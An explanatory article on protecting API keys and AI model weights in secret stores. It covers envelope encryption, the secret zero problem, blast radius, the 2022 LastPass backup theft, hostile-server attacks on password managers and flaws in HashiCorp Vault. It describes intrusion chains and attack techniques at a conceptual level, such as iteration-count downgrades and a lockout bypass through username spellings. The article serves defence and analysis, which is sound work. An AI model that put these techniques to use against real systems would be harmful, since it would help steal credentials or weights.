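# Storing model weights and API keys so that one compromise does limited damage

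## What a secret store does and what can be taken from it

AI developers hold two kinds of data worth stealing: secrets and model weights. Secrets are small pieces of data, namely passwords, encryption keys and API keys. A program sends an API key to a service to prove which account it acts for, so anyone who has the key can use the account. Model weights are the large set of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

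A secret store keeps secrets and gives them to authorised people or programs. Without one, keys end up in source code, configuration files and chat messages, and nobody knows how many copies exist or who has read them. Keeping the keys in one place solves this problem but makes the store a target. How much an intruder gains by breaking in depends on how the store is built, which is easiest to see by following a single key.

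### The path of one API key

A hypothetical company runs its support chatbot on a language model rented from an outside provider. The provider has issued the company an API key, which the chatbot needs every time it answers a customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents how its secret store, Secrets Manager, handles such a key.

When an engineer saves an API key under a name, the store requests a new 256-bit key from a key management service (KMS), a separate service that holds encryption keys and uses them on request. The KMS returns the 256-bit key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a long-term key that stays inside the KMS. The store encrypts the API key with the readable form, wipes that form from memory, and saves the encrypted API key together with the encrypted 256-bit key.

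When the chatbot starts up, it logs in to the store and requests the secret by name. The store checks a policy that lists who may read what. If the policy allows the request, the store sends the encrypted key to the KMS. The KMS separately checks whether this caller may use the long-term key, then decrypts the key it was sent and returns it. The store can use the returned key to decrypt the API key, deliver the API key over an encrypted connection and wipe its working copy.

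Each request to the KMS includes the secret's identifier and version, and decryption fails if these differ from the ones used at encryption. The KMS log can therefore link a decryption to one secret and one caller. For batch requests, however, the store can reuse a key it has already decrypted, so the log may show fewer decryptions than there were reads.

After the secret store delivers the API key, the chatbot must keep it in memory as plain text, because the provider accepts only the string itself. The store's encryption does not protect that copy.

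### Envelope encryption and the key that stays put

The fresh key in this account is a data key: it encrypts the content. The long-term key is a wrapping key: it encrypts the data key. Using the two together is envelope encryption, which AWS writes out in two lines that amount to this:

- ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, secret)
- wrapped key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

The store can keep the encrypted secret and the wrapped data key together, since neither is useful without the wrapping key. To read the secret, the store unwraps the data key and then uses it to decrypt the secret.

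Size is one reason for having two layers. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives 64 KiB as the most data its KMS will encrypt or decrypt in one call. An API key is small enough to send to the KMS directly, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 15 million calls. With envelope encryption, a company encrypts the weights near where they are stored, and the KMS handles only the 32-byte data key. Google Cloud also advises generating a new data key at every write and never using the same one for two users' data, so that a leaked data key decrypts very little.

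Replacing a wrapping key takes little work for the same reason: the owner re-encrypts only the short data keys, not the content. But according to AWS, after a customer switches a secret to a new wrapping key, the old one can still decrypt the existing versions. Only versions saved after the switch depend on the new key alone. Changing only the wrapping key after a break-in may therefore fail to shut the intruder out.

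One could encrypt the wrapping key under another key, and that key under another, but the chain has to end in a key that nothing else encrypts. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without releasing them, usually holds this last key. AWS states that its KMS keys never leave its HSMs unencrypted, so anyone who wants to use one has to call KMS.

That protects against copying but much less against misuse, since an intruder who can make the call gets the same result as the owner. In 2012, intruders reached one of Adobe's build servers, a machine that assembles software for release. The server could request signatures from Adobe's signing service but had no other rights over the keys. The intruders got two malicious programs signed as genuine Adobe software "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software," in Adobe's words as quoted by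 SiliconANGLE (2012). The private key never left its HSM, according to an Adobe spokesperson in SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*. Adobe still had to revoke the certificate for everything signed after 10 July and sign its legitimate products again. Its interim replacement for the signing service added offline checks by a person.

A 2026 theft targeted Resolv Labs, which issued a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of one dollar. A single signing key in AWS's KMS could approve the creation of new tokens. According to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, an anonymous write-up that relays the company's post-mortem, the intruders tried and failed several times to gain use of that key. They then took over a role that could edit the key's access policy and granted themselves permission to sign. They created 80 million tokens backed by almost nothing and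 came away with about $25 million.

CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* says that, in the same event, an attacker gained access to a private key, which could suggest the key was copied. Rekt's version fits better with how a KMS works and with an analysis by the blockchain firm Chainalysis, reported in CryptoPotato's *How the $25M Resolv USR Minting Heist Happened*. In that analysis, access to the KMS let the attacker authorise minting with the protocol's own permissions.

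An HSM still limits the damage in such cases, because the intruder can use the key only until the owner cuts off the calls, whereas a copied key works anywhere until every service stops accepting it. Cutting off the calls does not take back signatures the intruder has already obtained or secrets the KMS has already helped to decrypt.

### The first credential

The chatbot had to log in before the store would give it anything, but the store could not supply the credential it needed to log in. This is the bootstrap problem. Engineers also call the first credential "secret zero", and *Secret Zero*, a presentation by HashiCorp, the company behind the secret store Vault, lists creating it automatically and passing it to the right program among the field's big challenges. Logging in is easier for people because they can use many kinds of credential, as Aldridge observes in *Zero-Touch Machine Secret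 Access with Vault*. A server that restarts unattended has to find its credential somewhere. If the credential is in a file on disk, whoever reads the file can read everything the server may read, however good the encryption inside the store. NHI Management Group's *Workload identity and the secret zero problem in NHI governance* makes the general point that the most sensitive step takes place outside the store's protection.

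The remedies limit the first credential or replace it. NHI Management Group gives the example of a deployment pipeline that reaches the store with a temporary token and exchanges it for credentials that expire when the job ends. Another remedy is federated identity, in which the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity to the store, so nobody has to save a password. Some designs also require attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code it is running.

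These are real improvements, but they move the trust to whoever controls the platform. According to The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026), malware planted in a popular software package stole a developer's token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, and a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used the token to reach a service account. The victim's AWS environment accepted identities confirmed by GitHub, so the service account could obtain temporary AWS credentials, and the intruders needed no stored AWS key. The credentials were short-lived, but that did not protect the victim because of what they allowed the intruders to do.

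### What an intruder can come away with

"The store was breached" can describe four quite different losses.

The mildest loss is usually that of metadata, meaning data about the secrets. AWS encrypts a secret's value but not its name, description, tags, rotation settings or the identifier of its wrapping key. An intruder can't log in with this metadata but can learn from it which services the company uses and where to look next. Names alone can attract attention. In an attack that the security firm Sysdig observed in November 2025, described in @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), the intruders seem to have searched for cloud storage folders with names typical of AI tools. They found some that were open to the public and contained working credentials.

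How much an intruder gains from stealing encrypted secrets depends on how easily they can reach the wrapping key. If the key sits in an HSM that the intruder cannot call, a copied database of ciphertext is nearly useless. If the key derives from something guessable, such as a person's password, the intruder can keep guessing offline, with no log of the attempts and no lockout. Later changes to the store don't affect a copy that has already been taken, so a wrapping key that leaks years afterwards still opens it. The only sure remedy is to replace the secrets themselves, so that the ones in the stolen copy no longer work.

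An intruder who obtains decrypted secrets can immediately act as their owner. Secrets can also leak in this form without a break-in. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor had put 844 MB of data from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a public GitHub repository, including administrator credentials for three government cloud servers and plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems. CISA says its logs show no use of the credentials from outside its own environments, but encryption would not have stopped anyone from using them. Still, each credential has a fixed scope and stops working when its owner cancels it.

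The power to issue new credentials has no such limit, and it is the worst of the four. UNC6426's temporary credentials belonged to an automation role that could create other roles. The intruders used it to create one with full administrator rights, and getting from the stolen token to that point took them less than 72 hours, The Hacker News reports. With the new role they read stored files, deleted production servers and databases, decrypted application keys and made the victim's internal code public. The expiry of the original credentials would no longer have stopped them. In the attack Sysdig observed, the intruders gained administrator rights in about eight minutes and held 19 separate identities by the end, including a new administrator account they had created, @IT reports. In such cases, cancelling the stolen credential does not cancel the ones the intruders have created since. The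 power to change who may use a key, as in the Resolv theft, belongs in the same class.

### Why model weights are a different problem

Developers can encrypt model weights with the same envelope encryption used for small secrets, but weights differ from small secrets in ways that change what a secret store can achieve.

An API key is a line of text that fits in a screenshot, but model weights are much larger. RAND (2024), a research organisation, says frontier models take up terabytes of storage and expects them to grow. It notes that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, for instance with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Weights are also easier to locate than most of what an AI company knows. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast them with research know-how,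 which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and which nobody can isolate as one digital object.

Model weights have to be kept in more places than a well-managed API key, which exists in the store and briefly in the memory of the programs that use it. Every group of servers that answers users' requests needs a copy of the weights, and RAND warns that developers can isolate the model only to a limited extent because customers expect it to be online at all hours. Those servers also need the weights decrypted the whole time they run, while a program can discard an API key after a call.

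A program must hold the whole string to use an API key, but a customer using a model needs only its answers. According to RAND, most uses inside a company do not need free read access to the full weights either. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that resists copying, much as an HSM does for a key. As with an HSM, an intruder who controls the interface can still use what is behind it.

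The main difference between API keys and model weights is that an owner can cancel a stolen key, making the thief's copy useless. Nobody can cancel copied weights, which keep working on any suitable computer, and RAND sees no value in guarding the remaining copies of a model once it is public. In 2024 it counted at least one case, arguably two, of a leading model being "irreversibly leaked". Weights appeal to thieves because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimates that running a stolen model of that class would have cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

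Model weights sit in storage that a credential opens, so a stolen key that is valid for only a few hours can cause a permanent loss if that is long enough to copy the files.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a compromise is everything the intruder can reach or do before someone cuts off their access. It depends on which secrets the intruder can reach, what each one permits, and how long each keeps working.

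The first factor is how many independent parties an intruder must compromise to read the secrets. A store is centralised if compromising one party, whether an operator, an administrator account or a machine, is enough to read every secret in it. It is distributed if the intruder has to compromise several independent parties, as with threshold schemes, in which any k of n holders must act together to use or rebuild a key. AWS can replicate a secret to data centres in several regions and encrypt each copy under a local wrapping key, but if one administrator account controls all the regions, the store is still as centralised as before. Google Cloud makes a good argument for centralisation, which is that a central key service provides a single point at which to audit and restrict access. However, that single point also makes an intruder's work easier.

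Using several separate stores, each centralised, is a middle option between one big store and a threshold scheme. Separate wrapping keys provide part of the same separation inside one product. By default, AWS uses one wrapping key for an account's secrets and lets every identity authorised for Secrets Manager use it through the store, so the key doesn't separate access to one group of secrets from access to another. A customer who creates a key for each group can set separate permissions on each key.

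Organisations seem to manage the time factor worst. The CISA credentials were public for almost six months while nine automated warnings went unanswered, and the agency took more than 48 hours after KrebsOnSecurity's alert to invalidate the cloud keys. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* dates the intruder's first malicious change to 07:21 on 14 May and the start of code copying to 13:28 that day. It puts the suspension of all known affected credentials at 19:33 on 16 May, 60 hours after the first change. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the LiteLLM project flagged an exposed master key in May but left it live until an intruder used it in October. When many credentials are waiting to be replaced, the order matters. GitHub's security chief, Wales, reported in *Investigation update* that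 her team replaced the highest-impact credentials first.

An invented example shows how the factors interact. A company has 200 equally powerful API keys. Its staff notice a break-in after two hours, then replace the keys in batches of 20, finishing one batch each hour. Adding up the hours that each stolen key keeps working gives a rough measure of the damage in key-hours.

| Arrangement | What the intruder controls | Keys reached | Last stolen key replaced | Key-hours |
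|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store of 200 | An account that reads the store | 200 | Hour 12 | 1,500 |
| Ten stores of 20 | An account that reads one store | 20 | Hour 3 | 60 |
| Ten stores of 20, no usable logs | An account that reads one store | 20 | As late as hour 12 | 150 on average |
| Ten stores of 20, one shared administrator | The administrator account | 200 | Hour 12 at best | 1,500 or more |

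Splitting the store cuts the number of stolen keys by a factor of ten and the key-hours by a factor of 25, because the queue for replacement is also shorter. Much of the reduction in key-hours depends on having logs that show which store the intruder read. Without that information, the staff must replace all 200 keys in an arbitrary order, which leaves some of the 20 stolen keys usable for longer.

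Separation makes losing every key at once much less likely, but it does not make break-ins rarer. Suppose 200 keys are held either in one store or across ten small ones, and each store has an independent 5% chance of a breach each year. Both arrangements lose an average of ten keys a year, and the yearly chance of at least one breach is higher with ten stores, at 40%. However, the chance of losing all 200 keys in a year drops from 5% to about one in ten trillion, and the average yearly damage falls from 75 key-hours to 30.

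The shared administrator account removes most of the benefit of splitting the secrets among ten stores. If the account has a 2% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of losing everything returns to 2%, and the average damage rises to about 60 key-hours, not far below that of the single store. Even this estimate is optimistic, since it assumes the intruder creates no new accounts before the staff finish. Less visible links between the stores would have the same effect, such as a software flaw in all ten, a deployment system that holds a login for each, or a password to the other nine among the 20 secrets in the first.

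## LastPass in 2022: stolen backups with encrypted passwords and readable website addresses

LastPass sells a password manager, a program that keeps passwords in an encrypted vault and fills them in on websites. In August and September 2022, an intruder copied a backup of customers' vaults. LastPass had kept keys to the backup in the LastPass vaults of four of its own engineers, and this hidden link between the two stores gave the intruder a way in. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, investigated for almost three years, and its *Penalty Notice* (2025) traces the intruder's steps in detail.

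LastPass never held the keys to its customers' passwords, so the intruder could not steal those keys from the company. The intruder got a large amount of encrypted data and a smaller amount of unencrypted data.

### A key made from a password

LastPass encrypts passwords on the customer's device. The device turns the customer's master password into a 256-bit key, encrypts the vault's passwords and notes with that key, and sends LastPass the ciphertext. When the customer types the master password on a second device, that device downloads the ciphertext and computes the same key. This is called client-side encryption, and password manager vendors advertise it as "zero knowledge". LastPass stores neither the master password nor the key, unlike a hosting platform, which has to read its customers' secrets to run their programs.

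The device computes the key with PBKDF2, a standard function for turning passwords into keys. PBKDF2 puts the password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse, and repeats this for many thousands of rounds. Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, set out LastPass's two derivations, which come to this:

- vault key = PBKDF2(master password, email address, number of rounds)
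- login hash = PBKDF2(vault key, master password, 1 round)

The email address acts as a salt, an extra input that gives two customers with the same master password different keys. To log the customer in, the device sends the login hash to LastPass, whose server compares it with the hash it received at registration. The server cannot work backwards from the hash to the vault key or the password.

The rounds slow down guessing. A customer computes the key once per login and hardly notices the delay, but a thief who tries a billion passwords has to run all the rounds for each one. The default in 2022 was 100,100 rounds, according to the ICO, and customers could change it. LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000.

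Unlike a random wrapping key in an HSM, the vault key is only as hard to find as the master password behind it.

The backup also had an outer layer of encryption. LastPass regularly copied its customer database to Amazon's cloud storage, which encrypted the whole copy with a key that LastPass supplied and managed. Anyone who got through this layer could read everything except the fields that customers' devices had already encrypted with the customers' own keys.

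### From source code to the backup

To read the backup, an attacker needed an access key for the cloud storage, the backup key, and a key to decrypt the backup key, which LastPass stored only in encrypted form. The encrypted backup key was among the company's source code, and the decryption key was in the work vaults of four senior engineers.

On 11 August 2022 an Amazon monitoring service alerted LastPass that someone had used a developer's account to try commands it had no permission to run. An intruder had taken over the developer's company laptop and entered the development environment after the developer had passed the multi-factor login. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. These contained some company credentials in plain text and others, including the backup key, in encrypted form, but no customer data. LastPass never found out how the intruder got into the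 laptop, because the intruder had covered their tracks and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time.

LastPass replaced the plain-text credentials first, then the storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. It believed the backup key was still safe because the decryption key was stored elsewhere. This order was reasonable given what LastPass knew, but its information was already out of date.

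On 12 August, a day after the alert, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers. The ICO writes of a single "threat actor" but has no proof that the same people carried out both intrusions. The engineer was running a version of Plex, a program for streaming films at home, with a known flaw that let outsiders run commands on the machine. The intruder installed a keylogger, which recorded the engineer's master password. The engineer had linked their work and personal LastPass accounts, as LastPass encouraged staff to do, so one master password opened both. The accounts also required a one-time code, but the intruder bypassed this with a stolen cookie that marked the engineer's device as trusted.

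Someone other than the engineer opened the work vault on 19, 20 and 22 August. The vault held the decryption key and a storage access key. LastPass had finished replacing its access keys on 18 August, so the vault presumably already contained the new ones. The intruder used the keys from the vault and the encrypted backup key from the source code to copy the backup between 19 August and 22 September.

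LastPass did not notice the copying. On 15 September, almost four weeks after it began, the company's chief executive told customers that there was no evidence that the August incident had involved customer data or vaults. That may have been true of the laptop intrusion, the only one the company knew about. Meanwhile LastPass was rebuilding its development environment, which took six weeks, and it replaced the backup key in the process. The copying stopped at roughly the time the rebuild would have ended, so the new key may have stopped it.

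The intruder's activity looked like the engineer's ordinary work and set off no alert until 15 October. That alert went to a mailing list where all but one of the recipients worked for GoTo, LastPass's sister company, and neither company was sure who should handle it. LastPass's security team learned of it on 2 November. Amazon confirmed on 15 December that the customer backup had been stolen, nearly four months after the copying started.

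Keeping the decryption key away from the source code protected the backup from the laptop intrusion. It failed against the next intrusion because one engineer's vault contained everything the intruder still needed. Any of the four engineers with access could unlock the backup key without another's approval, so an intruder had to compromise only one of them. Client-side encryption didn't protect the engineer's vault because the keylogger captured the master password as the engineer typed it.

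### What the thief could read

The ICO's figures cover people in the UK with personal or family accounts.

| Data in the backup | State after the theft | UK customers |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | Readable | 1,631,410 |
| IP addresses of customers' devices | Readable | 1,631,410 |
| Telephone numbers | Readable | 248,407 |
| Names | Readable | 159,809 |
| Billing or other physical addresses | Readable | 118,103 |
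| Addresses of websites saved in vaults | Readable | No separate figure |
| Usernames, passwords, secure notes and form data in vaults | Encrypted | 1,216,107 |

The worldwide numbers must be far higher, since Malwarebytes' *LastPass updates security notice with information about a recent incident* (2023) cites reports of more than 33 million users and 100,000 business customers. For business customers, the readable data also included company names and tax numbers.

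LastPass (2022) told customers that the vault files contained "unencrypted data, such as website URLs". Sophos, a security company, pointed out that "such as" could mean other fields were readable too. The ICO later reported that website addresses were the only unencrypted data in the vaults.

A thief can use the readable website addresses to decide which vaults are worth attacking. Each customer has a different salt, so the thief can't compute the key for "sunshine1" once and try it on a million vaults. Each guess has to go through the full number of rounds separately for each vault, so a thief with limited computing power has to choose which vaults to attack. A vault that lists a cryptocurrency exchange probably contains a way to get money, and one that lists the sign-in page of a cloud or AI provider may well contain an API key. Email and company addresses also help the thief tell a firm's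 engineer from a student.

Scarlata and colleagues found that LastPass's server stores each account's number of rounds unencrypted, so a thief with a copy of the database could probably also use it to pick out the accounts where each guess takes the least computation.

A thief can also use the readable data to get around the encryption. A thief who knows someone's email address, telephone number and bank can send a convincing message in the bank's name, and the ICO warns of this kind of phishing. A thief can also look up passwords that leaked from other sites under the same email address and try those first.

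### The arithmetic of guessing

To test a guess, a thief derives a key from it and tries the key on one encrypted field. If readable text comes out, the guess was right. With no lockout to stop the guessing, the time needed is:

time = guesses × rounds per guess ÷ hashes per second

This example assumes that the thief's equipment computes 10 billion hashes per second, counting each round as one hash. Equipment ten times as fast would divide every result by ten. The 5,000-round column is an example of an account left on a low setting, and the other two columns use LastPass's default in 2022 and its later default.

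| Master password | Guesses to cover every possibility | 5,000 rounds | 100,100 rounds | 600,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 10 billion likeliest | 10 billion | 83 minutes | 28 hours | 7 days |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 29 hours | 24 days | 145 days |
| Twelve random letters and digits | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 51 million years | 1 billion years | 6 billion years |

On average the thief finds a random password in half these times.

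The strength of the password matters much more than the number of rounds. Going from 5,000 rounds to 600,000 makes guessing 120 times slower, about the same gain as adding one or two random letters to the password. Extra rounds help most with moderately strong passwords, where they can turn a day of guessing into several months. They can't protect a password near the top of a thief's list, and a long random password hardly needs them.

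Readable website addresses let the thief choose which vaults to attack. By the same figures, a thief with 100 such machines would need about 39 years to try the 10 billion most likely passwords on each of the 1,216,107 UK vaults, assuming all use 100,100 rounds. If one vault in a hundred lists a cryptocurrency exchange, trying only those would take about 20 weeks.

In its notice of 22 December 2022, LastPass told customers who used its default settings that guessing their master password would take "millions of years" and that they did not need to do anything. At the assumed speed and 100,100 rounds, an attacker could make about 3 × 10¹⁸ guesses in a million years. A password of twelve random characters would take a thousand times as many, so the statement is true for such passwords. But no setting can make people choose passwords at random, and a long password made of a pet's name and a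 year may take only hours to guess.

LastPass suggested that customers who had not followed its defaults consider changing the website passwords in their vaults. The next day, the University of Twente (2022) advised its LastPass users, whatever their settings, to change their master password and every password in their vaults. The university's advice was better because customers are poor judges of how guessable their own passwords are.

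Changing only the master password would not have helped, because the stolen copy still opens with the key made from the old password. Moving to 600,000 rounds after the theft did not make that copy harder to open either. Customers had to replace the stored secrets, one website at a time. A cryptocurrency wallet key is harder to replace than a password or an API key, because no company can cancel it and the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief does.

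### The cryptocurrency thefts and the fine

According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT found that hackers stole $12.38 million from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024, more than two years after the intruder copied the backup.

That suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone opened the stolen vaults. The delay is consistent with a thief working through them slowly, and a thief who could read the website addresses would look for wallets. But a company with tens of millions of users will have customers among the victims of almost any large theft. The link would be strong if the victims had kept their wallet keys only in LastPass and nothing else connected them.

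Almost a year after those thefts, the ICO wrote that it had seen no evidence that anyone had read vault data in unencrypted form or that customers had suffered material harm. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a thief who guesses passwords on a private machine leaves no trace that LastPass or a regulator could find, and a customer who loses money may never learn how the thief got the key.

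The ICO imposed a penalty of £1,228,283 on LastPass UK Ltd on 20 November 2025, and the ICO (2025) announced it on 11 December. The regulator found that the company had broken the security requirements of the UK's data protection law from 31 December 2021 to 31 December 2024 through two practices:

- LastPass let employees, including senior ones who held highly confidential company credentials, open their work vaults on personal devices.
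- It let them link their work and personal accounts under one master password.

The ICO accepted that banning these practices might not have kept the intruder out. The laptop intrusion succeeded even though the developer was using a company machine. But with separate accounts, the intruder would have had to stay hidden on the home computer until the engineer typed the work password, which would have added an obstacle and allowed more time to notice the break-in.

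In May 2025 the ICO had proposed a penalty of £2,696,745. The final figure includes a 30% reduction, which the regulator gave partly because the vaults were encrypted. It rated the infringements as low in seriousness and left the theft of the encrypted vault contents out of that rating because the thief could not use them in that form. That reasoning is right for customers with strong master passwords, but it seems too generous for those with weak ones, because encryption then only delays the thief. The ICO itself lists brute-force guessing among the harms that could still follow.

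### When the server is hostile

The thief of 2022 had a copy of the database but could not change what LastPass's servers did. An intruder who controls the servers can also send false data to customers' devices and see how they respond. Scarlata and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Università della Svizzera italiana tested whether the provider is still unable to read the vaults, as claimed, when an intruder has this control. In 2026 they published 12 attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane. Most of these 25 attacks recover passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Password Managers Allow Hackers to View and Change Passwords* gives a total of 27 attack scenarios because it also includes 1Password.

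The attacks work because the customer's device trusts data from the server, and none of them breaks the encryption itself. LastPass, for example, lets a company's administrators reset an employee's master password. To make this possible, the employee's browser extension gets the administrators' public keys from the server and uses them to encrypt a copy of the vault key. Only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt that copy. The extension did not check whose public keys these were, so a hostile server could supply its own and obtain the vault key at the employee's next login, even if no administrator had asked for a reset.

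The server also sets how many rounds the device uses. LastPass's client accepted a total of 3 instead of the usual 600,001 and then sent back the resulting login hash. Testing a password guess against that hash takes 1/200,000 of the usual computation. On the equipment assumed earlier, trying the 10 billion most likely passwords would take three seconds.

The website address field also gave attackers a way to leak passwords. LastPass encrypts each field of a vault entry separately but doesn't tie the ciphertext to its field. A hostile server could therefore put an encrypted password where the device expected an encrypted web address. The device would decrypt the password and send it to LastPass's icon server while trying to fetch the website's icon.

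It is debatable whether such a server is a fair test. The researchers argue that it is, because password managers attract capable attackers, secure messaging services already have to withstand hostile servers, and the vendors' advertising implies that their products can too. Dashlane, for example, promised that attackers could not steal the information "even if Dashlane's servers are compromised". However, the attacks require control of live servers, and some also require the customer to take a particular step, such as joining an organisation or sharing an item. Two of the attacks on Dashlane would take more than 126 days at normal speed. The researchers think that attackers would leave most users alone and that the danger is mainly to high-risk people and organisations.

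They also set aside the simplest attack, in which the vendor ships a program that sends it the master password. They argue that outsiders could detect such a program by auditing the code, and that a signed release would be proof of misconduct. Even so, customers of any of these products have to trust the vendor's software, regardless of what the server can read.

LastPass replied to the researchers that it does not design for a malicious server in general and relies on other controls to reduce the risk from its servers. That engineering choice is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with LastPass's assurance that nobody except the customer can access the vault, "not even LastPass". Bitwarden and Dashlane did not question the test.

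By the time the paper went to press, LastPass had closed the icon leak and paid the researchers two bounties. Dashlane had blocked four of the six attacks against it by refusing an outdated encryption mode, but planned no fix for the other two. One of those lets a hostile server read items that customers share with each other. Bitwarden had dealt with four of the twelve attacks against it and was working on more.

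The vendors mainly worried that changing the encryption would lock some customers out of their vaults, so their programs kept accepting old formats and weak settings. The researchers want vendors to drop these and use a separate key for each field, encryption that detects tampering, and independent checks on public keys. Bitwarden's fix for the reduced number of rounds is a compromise. Its client now refuses anything below 5,000 rounds, so a hostile server can still make guessing take 120 times less work, compared with 300,000 times less before.

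## HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur: flaws found in central secret stores in 2025

A LastPass customer can type a master password, but a program that restarts unattended has nobody to type one. The stores that companies use for programs therefore decrypt secrets on the server, so whoever controls the server can decrypt every secret in the store.

HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur are widely used central secret stores. In 2025, the identity security company Cyata found nine flaws in Vault and five in Conjur. An intruder could combine some of the flaws in either product to take control of its server.

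### Vault's chain of keys

Vault consists of a server program and a separate place for its data, such as a disk or a database. HashiCorp assumes that outsiders may be able to read the storage, so the server encrypts data before writing it there. HashiCorp's *How Vault works* calls this layer of encryption the barrier. Three keys are involved:

- The encryption key encrypts the secrets, along with most of Vault's other data.
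- The root key encrypts the encryption key.
- The unseal key encrypts the root key.

Vault uses envelope encryption with an extra layer. It keeps the encryption key and the root key in the same storage as the secrets, but only in encrypted form. Vault's one encryption key decrypts nearly everything, whereas AWS's store uses a new data key each time someone saves a secret.

By default, Vault splits its unseal key into five shares during setup, so nobody holds the whole key. Any three shares can rebuild it.

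A Vault server starts out sealed. It can find its storage but cannot decrypt it, and it accepts almost no commands except to check its status or unseal it. The holders enter their shares one at a time and can do so from separate computers. After the third share, the server rebuilds the unseal key, uses it to decrypt the root key, and uses the root key to decrypt the encryption key. The server stays unsealed until it restarts, someone seals it or its storage fails badly, according to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*. In a cluster of servers, the holders have to unseal each one separately.

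The shares protect only the unsealing step. Once the server is unsealed, a program can read a secret without any share-holder taking part, and a single machine has everything needed to decrypt the whole store.

Having three people on call for every restart is a burden, and HashiCorp suggests that most users will prefer auto-unseal, in which the server uses a KMS or an HSM to decrypt the root key at startup. Nobody has to enter shares, but the server needs permanent permission to call the KMS, and anyone who takes over the server gets that permission too.

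Auto-unseal also weakens Vault's emergency lock. An operator with root privileges can seal a server during a break-in, which wipes the root key from memory. If the server uses key shares, unsealing it takes three people holding shares. With auto-unseal, a restart is enough to unseal it, so staff also have to block the server's access to the KMS to keep it sealed.

### From a login to a secret

A client, which can be a program or a person, logs in to Vault with, for example, a password, a certificate or an account in the company's staff directory. Vault returns a token, a random string that the client includes in every later request. Each token is linked to policies, which list paths in the store and what the client may do at each path. The support chatbot from the earlier example might be allowed to read only the path that holds its API key.

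Vault denies any request that no policy allows. If a client has several policies, their permissions add up, and if two policies give different levels of access to the same path, the higher level applies. A client that collects policies over the years can therefore have more access than anyone intended.

When audit logging is on, Vault records each request and response before the client receives a secret. It hashes sensitive values in the log, so staff can see which path a client read without the log storing the secrets in plain text.

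Vault also stores its login, policy and logging settings behind the barrier, and administrators change them by sending requests to the server. These changes therefore appear in the log, but an intruder with an administrator's token can also change the store's defences remotely.

### A stolen disk and a running server

A thief who copies Vault's storage gets ciphertext and encrypted keys. The thief can tell that secrets exist, as HashiCorp's *Security model* states, but can't read them. Vault generates its keys at random, so a thief could not guess them the way attackers could guess the weak master passwords of some LastPass customers.

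The theft is worse if the disk also contains a way to decrypt the data. A server that uses auto-unseal needs a credential for its KMS, and HashiCorp's *Production hardening* warns customers in capital letters not to store it in plain text in the configuration file. A thief who found it might be able to use the KMS to decrypt the stolen root key, much as the LastPass intruder found what was needed to decrypt the backup in an engineer's vault. The operating system can also write parts of the server's memory to disk, to free up RAM or after a crash, and those parts may include encryption keys. HashiCorp tells customers to turn off both functions.

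Someone who can write to the storage can delete the data or put back an older copy without decrypting anything. The older copy might restore a permission that the owner had since withdrawn.

Vault does not protect secrets from an intruder who controls the unsealed server. The encryption key is in memory, and an intruder who reads it can decrypt the storage without a token, a policy check or a log entry. HashiCorp states that its security model does not cover memory analysis or code running on the host machine. That limit is reasonable, because software that decrypts secrets has to have the key somewhere. The safety of the secrets therefore depends on how hard it is for an outsider, or a user with few rights, to get control of the server.

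### The nine flaws in Vault

Cyata's researchers spent several weeks reading Vault's source code instead of using tools that test a program with random input. They concentrated on the code that receives requests, identifies their senders and applies the policies, looking for places where two parts of the program interpreted the same name or identity differently.

The scores in this table come from Cyata's list and use CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws.

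| What the flaw allowed | Score | What the intruder needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out which usernames exist (two flaws) | 3.7 and 5.3 | Network access to the login |
| Getting around the limit on failed logins | 5.3 | A valid username |
| Guessing the one-time code at login | 5.7 | The user's password |
| Reusing a one-time code in a Vault feature that handles such codes | 6.5 | A code that someone had already used |
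| Skipping the second factor for users in a staff directory | 6.5 | The user's password, and two particular settings |
| Impersonating another machine | 6.8 | The private key of a certificate that Vault trusted |
| Gaining root privileges | 7.2 | Permission to edit identities at Vault's top level |
| Running code on the server | 9.1 | Permission to configure the audit log at the top level, and a folder set up for plugins |

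Intruders could get around Vault's limit on failed logins by varying the spelling of a username. Vault counted failures separately for each spelling, while most staff directories treat many spellings as the same person. Cyata calculated that for one eleven-letter name, an intruder could make about 10 billion guesses instead of five. At 1,000 guesses a second this would take almost four months, and every guess would go through the server, where staff could notice it. The flaw was therefore less dangerous than the offline guessing in the LastPass case, but it removed the limit's protection for accounts with common passwords.

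The impersonation flaw affected machines that log in with a certificate. In one mode, Vault checked the certificate's key but not its name. A machine with a trusted key could claim another machine's name and receive some of that machine's permissions. Cyata says the flaw was over eight years old and, for the first seven years, let intruders bypass the certificate check altogether.

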